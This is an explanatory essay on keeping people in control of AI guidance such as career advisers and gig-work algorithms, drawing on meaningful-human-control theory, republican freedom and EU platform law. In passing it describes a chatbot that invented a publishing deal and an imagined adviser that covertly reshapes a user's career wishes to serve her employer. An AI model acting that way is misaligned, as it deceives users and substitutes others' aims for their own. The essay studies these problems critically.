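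An assistant's advice about how to live is also harder to check than the ordinary facts it gives Marta, which she can verify. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them and claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It sent him to a real place in his town to meet an agent, and nobody came. The missed meeting showed that the contract was made up, but no similar test could have shown whether he should build his life around poetry. Marta will live only one of the lives open to her, and being content with it would prove little about how she chose it, since, as Ji says, people can be satisfied with a life they drifted into or find a deliberately chosen one painful.

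She can only partly revoke a career choice, because resigning won't give her back two years of training or the job she left. The world may also change while she is committed. Ji gives the example of a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, just as AI is automating the simpler tasks that junior programmers used to do.

These difficulties would arise with any careers adviser, and a well-informed assistant helps with some of them. The greater threat to control comes when the assistant also helps to form the user's aim. Suppose that over several weeks it keeps describing interpreting as a way to "have more impact", and Marta starts to use the phrase herself. She then asks for impact when she specifies what she wants, and judges the assistant's suggestions by it. Even if she deletes her account, she might still want what the assistant taught her to want.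 She nominally keeps all three abilities, but each now depends partly on the system she was supposed to be controlling.

A teacher could have given Marta the same idea, so her position is worse only if the assistant is her main source of both the goal and the evidence for it. Ji wants AI systems to make the limits of prediction clear and to strengthen people's ability to form, question and revise their own goals. Marta can do some of this herself by delegating only part of the work. She can have the assistant find out what interpreters earn, how long the training takes and which hospitals are hiring, though its choice of facts will influence her too. To find out whether she likes the work, she could spend a day with a working interpreter. The assistant couldn't have told her this, and she can include what she learns in her next request.

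## The view that human control can be designed in

When Marta asked her chat assistant about careers, she had to protect her own control by delegating only part of the work and checking the rest herself. People who hold the third view want the builders of such software to provide much of that protection. They call the control they hope to build in "meaningful human control", a term from a debate about weapons.

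### From weapons to a theory of control

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics doubted that such weapons could tell civilians from soldiers. Some thought no machine should decide whether a person lives, and many feared that nobody could fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing. Many governments wanted humans to stay in control but didn't agree on what that meant, and according to Liu and Xu there is still no universally accepted definition.

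In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) sought a philosophical foundation for the idea of meaningful human control. They think it isn't enough to keep a human "in the loop" who approves each attack by an autonomous weapon, because that person may have too little information, or understand the machine too poorly, to do more than press a button when a light comes on. They turned to the debate on free will, where philosophers have long asked what kind of control makes people responsible for their actions.

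They took their answer from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. The process that leads her to act must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations it would lead her to recognise strong reasons and act on them. Someone with agoraphobia who knows he should go out to help a person in the street, but can't, fails this requirement. The process must also be her own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin are responsible for the decision, because they knew what they were relying on. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well but fails this second requirement, because the reasons are someone else's.

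Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into conditions that the machine and the people around it must meet.

### Tracking and tracing

Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies no matter how many layers of software separate people from the system's effects. The test for responsiveness, which comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. The system must also register the relevant facts about the world.

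Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier relied on the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour lead back to a proper moral understanding in at least one person who designs or interacts with it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately praise or blame her for those effects because of her role. The same person has to meet all of these requirements, so a weapon fails the condition if its programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility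 but don't know the limits.

Suppose a job site offers Marta a night job and she presses "accept". Tracking depends on what the site would have offered if her reasons had been different. She clicks after the site has chosen the offer, so her click doesn't change whether it would have sent the same job to a woman who couldn't work nights. Clicking also doesn't show her how the site ranks jobs or make anyone else answerable for the ranking.

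A system can also meet both conditions and still do harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to her reasons, and she understands what she is doing, so it is under meaningful human control. By the same logic, a company that knowingly exploits its users may have meaningful control over the software it uses to do so.

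### Near and distant reasons

A driver may want her car to turn right because she intends to leave the motorway, plans to go home, or wants to be rested for work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place such reasons on a continuous scale by how closely they influence what the system does, and only their relative positions matter. Immediate intentions, such as steering or braking, are the closest. Plans are more distant, followed by social norms and values, which are usually more general and may belong to a government or a whole society.

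Mecacci and Santoni de Sio analyse a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, by looking at how well the car responded to the driver's reasons. The car was responsive to his immediate intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But it wasn't responsive enough to his plan to arrive safely, because it didn't recognise the lorry, and it didn't slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings to take the wheel. They conclude that better automation can give people more control, as long as it responds better to the reasons that matter.

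They also offer a simple rule for conflicts. The system acts on the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In one of their stories, Lucy insists on driving home herself through thick fog. Her car lets her steer until it swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to keep going straight. John comes to the same wreck and wants to drive past. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the duty to rescue is more distant than any of his plans.

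Lucy would probably be glad of what her car did, but John might not be. Under the same rule, a career adviser could hide office jobs from Marta whenever the government declared a shortage of care workers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that a different rule could give more weight to individual freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should follow. The scale helps designers see the conflict, but they still have to decide whose reasons take priority.

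Users' impressions are an unreliable guide to whether a system tracks their reasons. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched interviews with 99 Tesla users for remarks about how safe they felt as the car braked, accelerated, or kept or changed lanes. In all 37 remarks about feeling unsafe, the car had not done what the driver wanted. But this was also true of 13 of the 54 remarks about feeling safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could quickly take over, while another thought the car was the better driver. Marta may likewise be happy with an adviser that ignores her reasons, and she would find it harder to notice that it had overlooked a career than that a car had missed a stop sign.

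### From conditions to designs

Engineers can't build a system from the tracking and tracing conditions alone. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues therefore propose four properties that are more practical. They developed these by brainstorming across several disciplines. One of their test cases is hiring software that scores applicants on their faces, words and tone of voice in recorded interviews. The software was trained on current employees' interviews and annual reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody gets an explanation of the scores.

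1. The system needs an explicit boundary around the morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate. A person can use a hammer as a weapon but ought to use it on nails. The hiring software can score a facial expression, and its designers must decide whether it ought to.
2. The people and the software need appropriate and compatible representations. They lack these if, say, a recruiter reads a high score for creativity as a sign of original ideas when it really reflects a resemblance to well-reviewed staff.
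3. A person's responsibility must match her ability and authority to control the system. A recruiter who can neither examine the scores nor change the pass mark shouldn't take all the blame for a bad rejection.
4. Explicit links must connect what the software does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. For a rejected applicant, this could mean a manager who knows that the rejection is hers to answer for.

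Designers also need to know what the control is for. Davidovic distinguishes five purposes and argues that they call for different arrangements. A public job centre, for example, might use software that ranks vacancies for unemployed people and can recommend stopping their benefits.

If the purpose is safety and accuracy, the centre should put staff wherever tests show that they reduce errors, even if that means they don't review individual cases. If it is responsibility, the centre needs a clearly designated official who knows enough to have good reason to rely on a recommendation. If it is dignity, a person may have to make the final decision to stop someone's benefits, even if the software makes fewer mistakes. Consent and democratic engagement require that the unemployed people themselves understand the ranking well enough to challenge it. If the purpose is institutional stability, or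 keeping the public's trust, the appearance of control might be enough. Davidovic doesn't settle whether keeping that trust is a good reason to have human control.

An official who signs every recommendation might therefore reassure the public without making the rankings more accurate. Marta's purpose is to pursue her own aims, and none of the five quite covers that. Consent comes closest, but she could understand and accept a system that serves her poorly.

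### A career adviser, step by step

Suppose Marta's employer, a care company, buys an adaptive career adviser for its staff. Marta wants to train as an interpreter. The company wants to keep her, the software provider wants the company to renew its contract, and the public wants enough care workers and fair treatment for all of them.

The designers must first decide whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that this depends on the system and the circumstances, and that it is partly a moral question. Since the adviser is presented as a way to help Marta with her own working life, her plans and values should come first. The company can reasonably decide which training it will pay for, and the law can forbid the adviser to discriminate. A shortage of care workers is a poor reason to hide a course from Marta, though it is a good reason to raise care workers' pay. The provider's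 wish for a new contract is irrelevant to which job would suit her.

The next step is to find out whose reasons the adviser actually responds to, by changing one party's reasons at a time and watching the recommendations. *CARE-Drive* (2026) takes a similar approach to driving models, testing from the outside whether their decisions respond to explicit human reasons. Suppose the adviser scores each option like this:

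Score = 0.6 × Pr(Marta accepts) + 0.4 × Pr(Marta still works for the company in a year)

For the interpreting course, the probabilities are 50% and 20%, so it scores 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. For a job as a team leader, they are 40% and 90%, so it scores 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60. Marta then tells the adviser that she really wants to interpret, which raises her chance of accepting the course to 80%. The course now scores 0.56, still less than the team leader job. If the company stopped caring about retention and the designers removed the second term, the course would score higher than the job, even at her original 50% chance of accepting it. In this case the company's reasons determine the recommendation, even though Marta's reasons affect the score.

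The last step is to ask who can answer for the advice. Marta takes the team leader job, misses the enrolment date for the course and finds that her new shifts leave no evenings for Spanish. She pressed "accept" without knowing about the retention term. The personnel manager chose "reduce turnover" from a menu and assumed the provider had checked what that option did. The provider's engineer knows the formula but thinks the company is responsible for how it uses the product. None of the three has both kinds of understanding that tracing requires.

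The company can repair this by teaching the personnel manager what the retention term does and making it clear that she answers for the results. The adviser might then meet both conditions, since it would track the company's reasons and its effects would trace back to the manager. It would be under meaningful human control, but not under Marta's, because the theory requires only at least one responsible human somewhere in the chain, who need not be the person receiving the guidance. To protect Marta, the designers have to add a requirement that the adviser respond to her reasons when they conflict with the company's.

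### When the system has shaped the reasons

Suppose they do add it. They remove the retention term, so the adviser ranks options only by how likely Marta is to accept them. But it keeps learning, and finds that care workers accept more of its suggestions after reading cheerful stories about team leaders. There are many team leader jobs and few places on the interpreting course. The adviser shows Marta the stories all spring, and by summer she wants to lead a team.

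The adviser now passes the tracking test because it recommends the job she wants and would recommend the course if she still wanted to interpret. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer following a room's temperature. A thermometer with a hidden heater that warmed the room to match the reading would also seem very accurate. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the person's reasons, but it doesn't restrict where those reasons came from.

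Fischer and Ravizza require that the process leading to an action be the person's own, which excludes manipulation, subliminal persuasion and even strong nudging. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven changed this requirement in their tracing condition, which requires that some human properly understand the system. An engineer who had planned the effect of the stories and accepted responsibility for it would satisfy the tracing condition, but that would not settle whether Marta's new wish is her own.

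Designers could restore the original requirement by asking whether Marta has taken responsibility for the process that formed her wish. She might have done so if she knew what the stories were for and chose to keep reading them, like someone who knowingly relies on a coin toss. This would deal with a hidden campaign, but it is less useful when the influence is open and slow, because a person can agree to each story without foreseeing how a hundred of them will change her.

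The scale of reasons can help if the adviser has changed only Marta's more immediate wishes. If she still values being home in the evenings, designers can treat her new enthusiasm for late shifts as conflicting with that value and give the value priority. But the stories may have changed her values too, and designers would then have no unchanged value to check her wishes against.

Herman Veluwenkamp's criticism of the theory suggests a more promising answer. He distinguishes motivating reasons, the considerations that move a person to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it, but the weather gives her no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control must concern normative reasons. A person with an addiction has plenty of motivation but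 lacks the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping.

On this reading, Marta's new wish doesn't settle the matter. The adviser would have to respond to facts such as her talent for languages and the hours and pay of each job. Someone must then judge which facts count and how much, and that raises the same worry about paternalism as Sunstein's choice engines. The adviser can also change some of the facts. The stories may have turned Marta into someone who would enjoy leading a team, and that enjoyment is a good reason for her to do it.

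Veluwenkamp also thinks that normative reasons make it harder to say who is responsible. Utilitarians, for example, hold that whatever increases happiness gives everyone the same reason to bring it about. If they are right, the reasons a system tracks belong to the designer as much as to the driver, so tracking can't show who controls the system. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are shared, or return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for the theory. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine responsibility. That simplifies the theory, but it removes the part that might have shown that the company, not Marta, controls the adviser.

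Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that many of people's reasons come from their roles. Their example is the head of a research group who uses an AI agent to handle her correspondence. As a supervisor, she has a reason to make time for her own students that a visiting journalist doesn't share. The reply works well for someone whose roles are settled, but less well for Marta, who is trying to decide which role to take on. Baum and colleagues limit their reply to cases where a person's role supplies the reasons.

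Baum and colleagues also propose a procedure that bears more directly on adaptation. Before the agent starts, its supervisor writes down its purposes and limits, the considerations that matter to her, and the situations in which it must hand a decision back. Later she inspects the pattern of its actions and revises the document. In their example, the agent has a sound reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The supervisor would have approved each refusal but is unhappy with the pattern. Baum and colleagues want her to judge the pattern by what she would endorse on reflection.

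Marta benefits most from writing the document before the adviser has had time to influence her. In January she might write that she wants to use her Spanish with patients and keep her evenings free. In July she could compare the adviser's recommendations with what she wrote and see how far they had moved from it, even if she now liked all of them. If they differed, she could ask, for example, which stories the adviser had shown her and why. A difference wouldn't prove that the adviser had misled her, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

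The procedure can also hide the problem, because the person revises the document after seeing what the agent has done. Baum and colleagues treat the person's reaction as a way to discover commitments she already held but had not written down. That seems right for the supervisor and her students. But if Marta reads the July recommendations, likes them and rewrites her aims to match, she could easily mistake a wish the adviser gave her for one she had all along. At the next inspection, the adviser's behaviour would then fit her written aims.

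The theory rightly focuses on whether the reasons are the person's own, but it doesn't yet offer a reliable way to tell when the system learns. Technical methods for limiting preference shift, which a later section examines, also need some standard for which changes to allow. In the meantime, Marta can keep the January page and, before rewriting it, talk it over with someone who hasn't been reading the same stories.

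## The view that control requires rights against whoever runs the system

Suppose Marta's employer meets every condition in the theory of meaningful human control. The career adviser responds to her plans, a manager who understands it is accountable for its effects, and nothing in the score rewards the company for keeping her. Then a new owner buys the company and puts the retention term back. The owner doesn't need Marta's consent and may not tell her. People who hold the fourth view say that she lacked control before the sale too, because she had good settings only as long as the company chose to keep them.

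### Freedom as non-domination

The argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. Its standard example is a slave with a kind master. Republicans think the slave is unfree even when his master leaves him in peace, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. They therefore reject the view that you are free whenever nobody interferes with you.

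Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) define domination more exactly in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*. B dominates A if and only if B can interfere with A's choices in ways that A can't control, whether or not B ever does so.

Someone can interfere with a choice without forbidding any of the options. Muldoon and Raekstad borrow an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a woman can choose X, Y or Z until another person attaches a penalty to Z. Her options are now X, Y and "Z-minus". She can still pick Z, and the penalty may be tiny, but the other person has changed what she can choose from.

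Muldoon and Raekstad use the term "algorithmic domination" for cases where an algorithm directly determines, at least in part, how the dominating power operates. Instructions reach a worker without a human having to interpret them first. In their view, the company's owners and managers are responsible, even if a program seems to be in charge, because they chose to install the system and they keep it running.

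This is why they have little faith in technology companies' promises to treat workers better. They say such promises haven't worked in other industries with low-paid workers and conflict with the companies' interests. The most important reason is that even a company that kept its promises would only be using its power more kindly, not giving it up.

It also makes the definition very demanding. Duolingo can change Marta's lessons without asking her, so on a strict reading it has some power over her too. But she can delete the app and lose very little. The complaint becomes serious when leaving is hard, and for most people few things are as hard to leave as a job. Santoni De Sio (2024), in *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, lists employers' new forms of control, which can lead to domination and exploitation, as the first of three risks AI poses to freedom. He helped devise the tracking and tracing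 conditions, and he still thinks good design can promote workers' freedom, so one person can hold both the third view and much of the fourth.

### What it costs to turn down an order

Researchers call it algorithmic management when software takes over a manager's work of assigning tasks, tracking workers and judging them. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe how companies like Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire and fire workers, assign tasks and set pay. The practice began in food delivery and ride-hailing and has since spread to care work and translation, which are close to Marta's present job and the one she hopes for.

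The companies advertise this as freedom because people can work when and where they like. Workers in the studies that Muldoon and Raekstad draw on do enjoy choosing when to log on. But Hickson (2023), in *Freedom, domination and the gig economy*, argues that the idea of freedom behind the advertising hides serious threats to these workers' liberty. One worker's week shows where those threats might lie.

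Ines, an imagined courier, delivers restaurant meals in a European city. She has no fixed hours. Each offer appears on her phone with a price and a few seconds to decide. She can refuse any order, but she may not know enough to decide sensibly. When Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied Uber in 2016, drivers could see a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so they couldn't tell whether a trip would be too short to be profitable or would leave them stranded across town. A company that shows destinations today could later hide them. The price can change from minute to minute and from worker to worker, and Ines has to guess whether a better offer is coming and whether refusing this one will affect what she sees next.

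The app records every refusal in her acceptance rate. According to platform.coop's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies*, workers who reject too many offers get lower reputation scores and then fewer chances to earn. Muldoon and Raekstad report that a high acceptance rate can bring guaranteed hourly pay, while a low one can lead to review or dismissal.

When a platform pays bonuses, refusing an order can cost a courier money. Suppose, with invented figures, that the platform pays €40 extra to couriers who end the week with an acceptance rate of at least 90%. Ines has accepted 36 of 40 offers, or 90%, when the last offer of the week arrives. It is €4 for a long ride uphill in the rain. If she refuses it, her rate will fall to 36 of 41, or 87.8%, and she will lose the bonus. In Pettit's terms, the bonus has replaced her option of refusing the order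 with the option of refusing minus €40.

That could be a lot of money to her. *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, published in March 2026 by French public research institutes and the charity Médecins du Monde. The survey found that couriers worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. That is about €250 a week at most, so €40 would be roughly a sixth of a courier's weekly income.

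Ines can't opt out of customer ratings. If she refuses to carry someone's shopping up five flights of stairs, the customer may give her one star. In a study that Muldoon and Raekstad cite, drivers whose average fell below 4.7 out of 5 began to fear for their jobs. If the app averaged her last 100 ratings, eight one-star ratings and 92 five-star ratings would give her a 4.68.

The heaviest penalty is deactivation, the industry's word for closing a worker's account. Uber's policy lets drivers cancel a trip for safety reasons without penalty, but researchers have found that drivers accept passengers who seem dangerous because they fear deactivation. The Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United, which campaign on drivers' behalf, surveyed 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California in 2023. Two in three had been temporarily or permanently deactivated, and driving was the main source of income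 for 81%. The survey also found that 18% had lost their car after a deactivation and 12% had lost their home. Deactivated drivers had more reason to respond, so the two-in-three figure may be too high for drivers in general, but even a much lower rate would explain why drivers are wary of refusing passengers.

The platform therefore lets Ines refuse any order but sets the penalty for each refusal. It could raise the threshold from 90% to 95% next Monday. On the republican definition, even a courier who was content with the 90% rule would be working under someone else's discretion. Surveys can't easily detect this, because workers have nothing to report if the company hasn't used its power.

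### Penalties that nobody can foresee

Ines could at least work out what she would lose by refusing the last order. Donoghue (2025), in *Freedom under algorithms*, writes about workers who can't. He argues that people choose freely only if they can reasonably foresee what their choices will lead to. He imagines a diner who always orders the healthiest dish to improve her health, but the waiter brings something different every time. Although she has plenty of choices, they don't improve her health.

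Donoghue gives two reasons why software makes work more like that restaurant. The technical reason is that a system which learns from data and keeps adapting to conditions across a city may treat the same act differently from one week to the next. The social reason is that people learn from childhood to guess how other people will react, and that knowledge is little help with a program.

His best example is a courier for Amazon Flex, the company's parcel delivery app, whose first shift took him into central London. As it got late, he took about a dozen parcels back to the depot rather than ring doorbells when people might be asleep. The next day he received what looked like an automated email telling him he should have tried to deliver every parcel. He wrote back asking for some slack on his first day, and received a reply repeating the rule. Most people would expect a human supervisor to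 understand the request, even if the supervisor turned it down.

Fixed prices would help drivers more than better explanations would. A driver might learn from an explanation that three more trips on Friday evening would have earned her a £75 bonus. Donoghue thinks such explanations are useful but mostly come too late, because they describe a past decision and the system may have changed by the time the driver acts on them. A British drivers' union has demanded that Uber replace its changing fares with £2.50 a mile plus 50p a minute. A driver could then work out, before accepting, that a four-mile trip lasting 20 minutes pays £20.

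But people can predict a rule without having any control over it. A company could publish a harsh penalty in plain language, apply it the same way every time and still change it whenever it liked. Fixed prices would answer Donoghue's complaint about foresight, but Muldoon and Raekstad would want to know who could change them.

### What the law grants, and to whom

The broadest European protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if other legislation authorises it or if the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, people can still give their side, contest the decision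 and ask for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap. When a careers site ranks an insurance internship first, it makes a suggestion, and Owen makes the decision. A dismissal recommended by software may also fall outside the article if the manager who approves it really considers it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

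Platform workers have a more detailed law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Some of its rights apply to everyone who works through such a platform, and others only to those who count as employees.

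| Right under the directive | Employees | Self-employed workers |
|---|---|---|
| To know the main factors in automated decisions and their relative importance | Yes | Yes |
| To have a human decide on suspending or closing an account | Yes | Yes |
| To get an explanation, and a written answer within two weeks to a request for review | Yes | Yes, unless they are also "business users" |
| To take their ratings and reviews elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
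| To have representatives consulted before the company introduces or substantially changes the systems | Yes | No |

Under the first right, the platform would have to tell Ines that it uses her acceptance rate and how much that rate counts compared with, say, her ratings. It would have to do so by her first working day, and again before any change that affects her working conditions. The directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union.

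An earlier EU regulation defines "business users" as people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online marketplace as part of their trade. That regulation has its own complaint procedures, but excluding business users from the directive's right to an explanation and review leaves some self-employed workers without that right.

Much therefore depends on whether Ines is an employee. The directive requires courts to presume that she is one if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her work, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. These facts include its use of automated systems to organise the work, so the acceptance rate that limits her choices could also help her win employee status. The European Commission has estimated that platforms wrongly classify about one in five of their workers as self-employed. Each country largely decides for itself what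 counts as control because governments couldn't agree on common criteria, as Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* recounts.

Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that only four had done so. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted three, without Lithuania, and found that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. Some of the countries that missed the deadline already have part of what the directive requires. Malta and Cyprus give platform workers employee status, and Spain and Belgium introduced their own presumptions of employment in 2021 and 2023. Bulgaria, Sweden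 and the Czech Republic had also met parts of the directive, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026).

The delay matters because a directive tells governments to make law, and a worker generally can't rely on it in court against a private company until they have done so. Slovakia has acted, but if Ines rides in Berlin instead of Bratislava, she has to rely mainly on the privacy regulation and whatever German law already gave her. The Commission can take late governments to court, and Germany was fined €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a different directive, on whistle-blowers. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive. The European Trade Union Confederation, in a guide for its members (ETUC (2026)), accuses platforms of trying to dilute, delay or distort it, though the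 unions also have a stake in this.

The EU's AI Act reaches beyond platforms. Its high-risk category includes many systems used to recruit, monitor, promote or dismiss workers, and many used to admit students, assess them or steer their learning. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Employers and schools that use them must assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties are now due to apply from December 2027. They could cover a tutoring system that Owen's university bought, but probably not the language app that Marta downloaded for herself. The overseer works for the school or employer, so the Act secures something close to the tracing condition without giving the student any control.

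In September 2026, California adopted a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. As with Article 22, any rule about decisions that software makes alone raises the problem of how much a human must do before the decision counts as hers.

### Could workers simply leave?

One objection is that competition makes most of this law unnecessary. If Ines dislikes the 90% rule, she can ride for another platform, and a company that loses enough couriers will have to change the rule. Capasso, who applies republican ideas to work that AI mediates, uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit", for leaving a bad organisation, and "voice", for trying to change it from within.

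Being able to leave does limit what a company can get away with, and it is a good reason not to worry much about the language app. It helps less when someone needs the money this week. Muldoon and Raekstad point out that workers can leave any particular employer but still have to work for some employer. If every platform in the city scores couriers in a similar way, switching lets Ines choose which company penalises her but changes little else. She also loses her ratings when she switches and has to build them up again.

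Law can make leaving a platform easier. The directive's right to take ratings and reviews elsewhere would let Ines show a rival platform that she is a good courier, although the rival wouldn't have to give her record any weight. Anyone who thinks competition can keep platforms from treating workers badly has a reason to support that right, even if they oppose the rest of the directive.

### Is a human boss any better?

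A human manager can also hand out bad shifts, play favourites and sack people. Muldoon and Raekstad agree, and say that software modifies bosses' existing domination of workers. Adams, in *Algorithmic Management*, complains that few writers on the subject have connected it with a wider critique of capitalism and its management. Most have concentrated on working conditions and assumed some idea of which conditions workers should accept.

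The objection therefore extends the republican argument well beyond software, but doesn't refute it. If the power to change someone's working conditions at will is wrong, it is also wrong in a restaurant kitchen that uses a paper rota. Muldoon and Raekstad accept that consequence. Someone who doesn't can still think that software makes the problem worse, because a human supervisor can watch only a few people at a time and sometimes makes allowances, whereas an app can adjust the pay of thousands of couriers every minute.

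Donoghue defends human bosses differently, arguing that workers can learn to predict even a bad one. An employee who sees that her manager is in a foul mood can wait until the next day to ask for a raise. This is true of some managers, but his evidence doesn't isolate the effect of having a human manager. In the British courier industry, he interviewed independent contractors under algorithmic management and employees under human managers. The employees felt more secure, but they also had a union, a grievance procedure and access to employment tribunals. Their union had won a ban on using tracking data to single out individuals for discipline, and a rule that a union representative must attend disciplinary meetings.

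These protections could explain much of the employees' security, whether a person or an algorithm managed them. Donoghue suggests that society may need to prohibit algorithms in some settings, but his interviews are at least as good a reason to give contractors a union and somewhere to appeal.

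## How to tell augmentation from steering

A right to challenge guidance is only useful to people who can tell when to use it. Ines knows that refusing an order will cost her €40. Users of a study app or a careers site see no such figure, so they have to work out for themselves whether the guidance serves their own aims (augmentation) or someone else's (steering). The same guidance can do both. For example, a maths teacher decides what her pupils will learn, and most of them can do more with their lives afterwards.

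People who try to distinguish augmentation from steering tend to ask who set the aim, whether the influence would still work if the user knew about it, whether she would endorse it on reflection, whether she can undo it, and whether it leaves her more capable. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) turns the last four tests into design requirements for AI assistants in virtual- and augmented-reality headsets. Each of the five tests gives the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others.

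### Where the five tests work and fail

We can settle many easy cases by asking who set the aim. Marta typed in her patient's address, so the route app is working for her. But the same test would wrongly count the maths teacher as steering the pupils, because they never asked to learn algebra.

It can also be hard to tell whose aim it was, because people often work out what they want while talking to the software. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, imagine a student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from a chatbot. They used language models to break 638 publicly available conversations into goals and small, checkable requirements, and to trace who contributed what. The chatbots did only 11–26% of the shaping of goals, depending on the task. They rarely set the overall goal but contributed much more to the detailed requirements,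 and in data analysis they ended up introducing more of these than the users did. If Marta asks for a plan to change career and the assistant adds "within a year" and "without retraining", the assistant has ruled out interpreting as a career, even though she set the aim.

People also misjudge their own contribution. When Kim and colleagues showed ten users an analysis of their own conversations, the users changed their estimates of who had contributed what by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample is small, but the result suggests that Marta shouldn't rely on her memory of whose idea something was.

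The disclosure test catches a secretly paid-for first place in Owen's list of internships, since he would probably have looked further down if he had known. It misses influence that works just as well when disclosed, like the tailored arguments that people noticed and still found persuasive. It also rules out some harmless help, such as a tutor calling a hard exercise "a warm-up" so that a nervous pupil will try it. The trick wouldn't work if the tutor explained it beforehand, even if the pupil badly wants to pass.

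When an influence annoys a user, a better test is whether she would endorse it on reflection. Piumsomboon describes a calendar that highlights recovery weeks and asks its owner to confirm before she schedules something over her rest days. She may resent the question when she is busy but still be glad of it when she remembers why she wanted the rest. The test fails for Marta after a spring of cheerful stories about team leaders, because the stories helped form the values she would use to judge their influence.

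Being able to undo things is valuable, but it doesn't reliably distinguish augmentation from steering. In another of Piumsomboon's examples, a shift manager in air traffic control reviews a queue of routings that an AI has drafted, and she can reverse any clearance before it goes out. Literacy is about as clear a case of augmentation as there is, yet nobody can unlearn how to read. Autoplay on a video site steers viewers even though they can switch it off in a second, and they can't recover the time they have already spent watching.

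The capability test works well for training. A trainee electrician might wear glasses that project arrows onto the panel she is wiring, with fewer arrows as she improves. If she can wire the next panel without the glasses, they have augmented her. But Marta's employer could steer her into a team leader's course that also taught her a great deal, and the test would class that as augmentation. It would also class the sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars as steered, even though she still goes where she wants.

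The tests fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use them together. Only the aim test directly checks where the guidance is taking someone. The others mostly help check whether its result can be trusted, for instance whether an aim Marta calls her own depends on something the assistant hasn't told her.

### Choosing every lesson but not the destination

A formal model makes it easier to see why the aim matters so much. Schaffter, Bounekkar and Negre (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, are interested in software that leads a user towards a goal over many steps, as in education, tourism or health care. They borrow from control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to keep machines such as aircraft on course, and treat the user as the thing to be guided:

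x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

- t counts the steps, such as lessons.
- x(t) is the user's state at step t, written as a list of n numbers. For a learner, these are her levels in n skills.
- A is an n × n table of numbers (a matrix) that describes how the state changes without any recommendations. It can represent forgetting.
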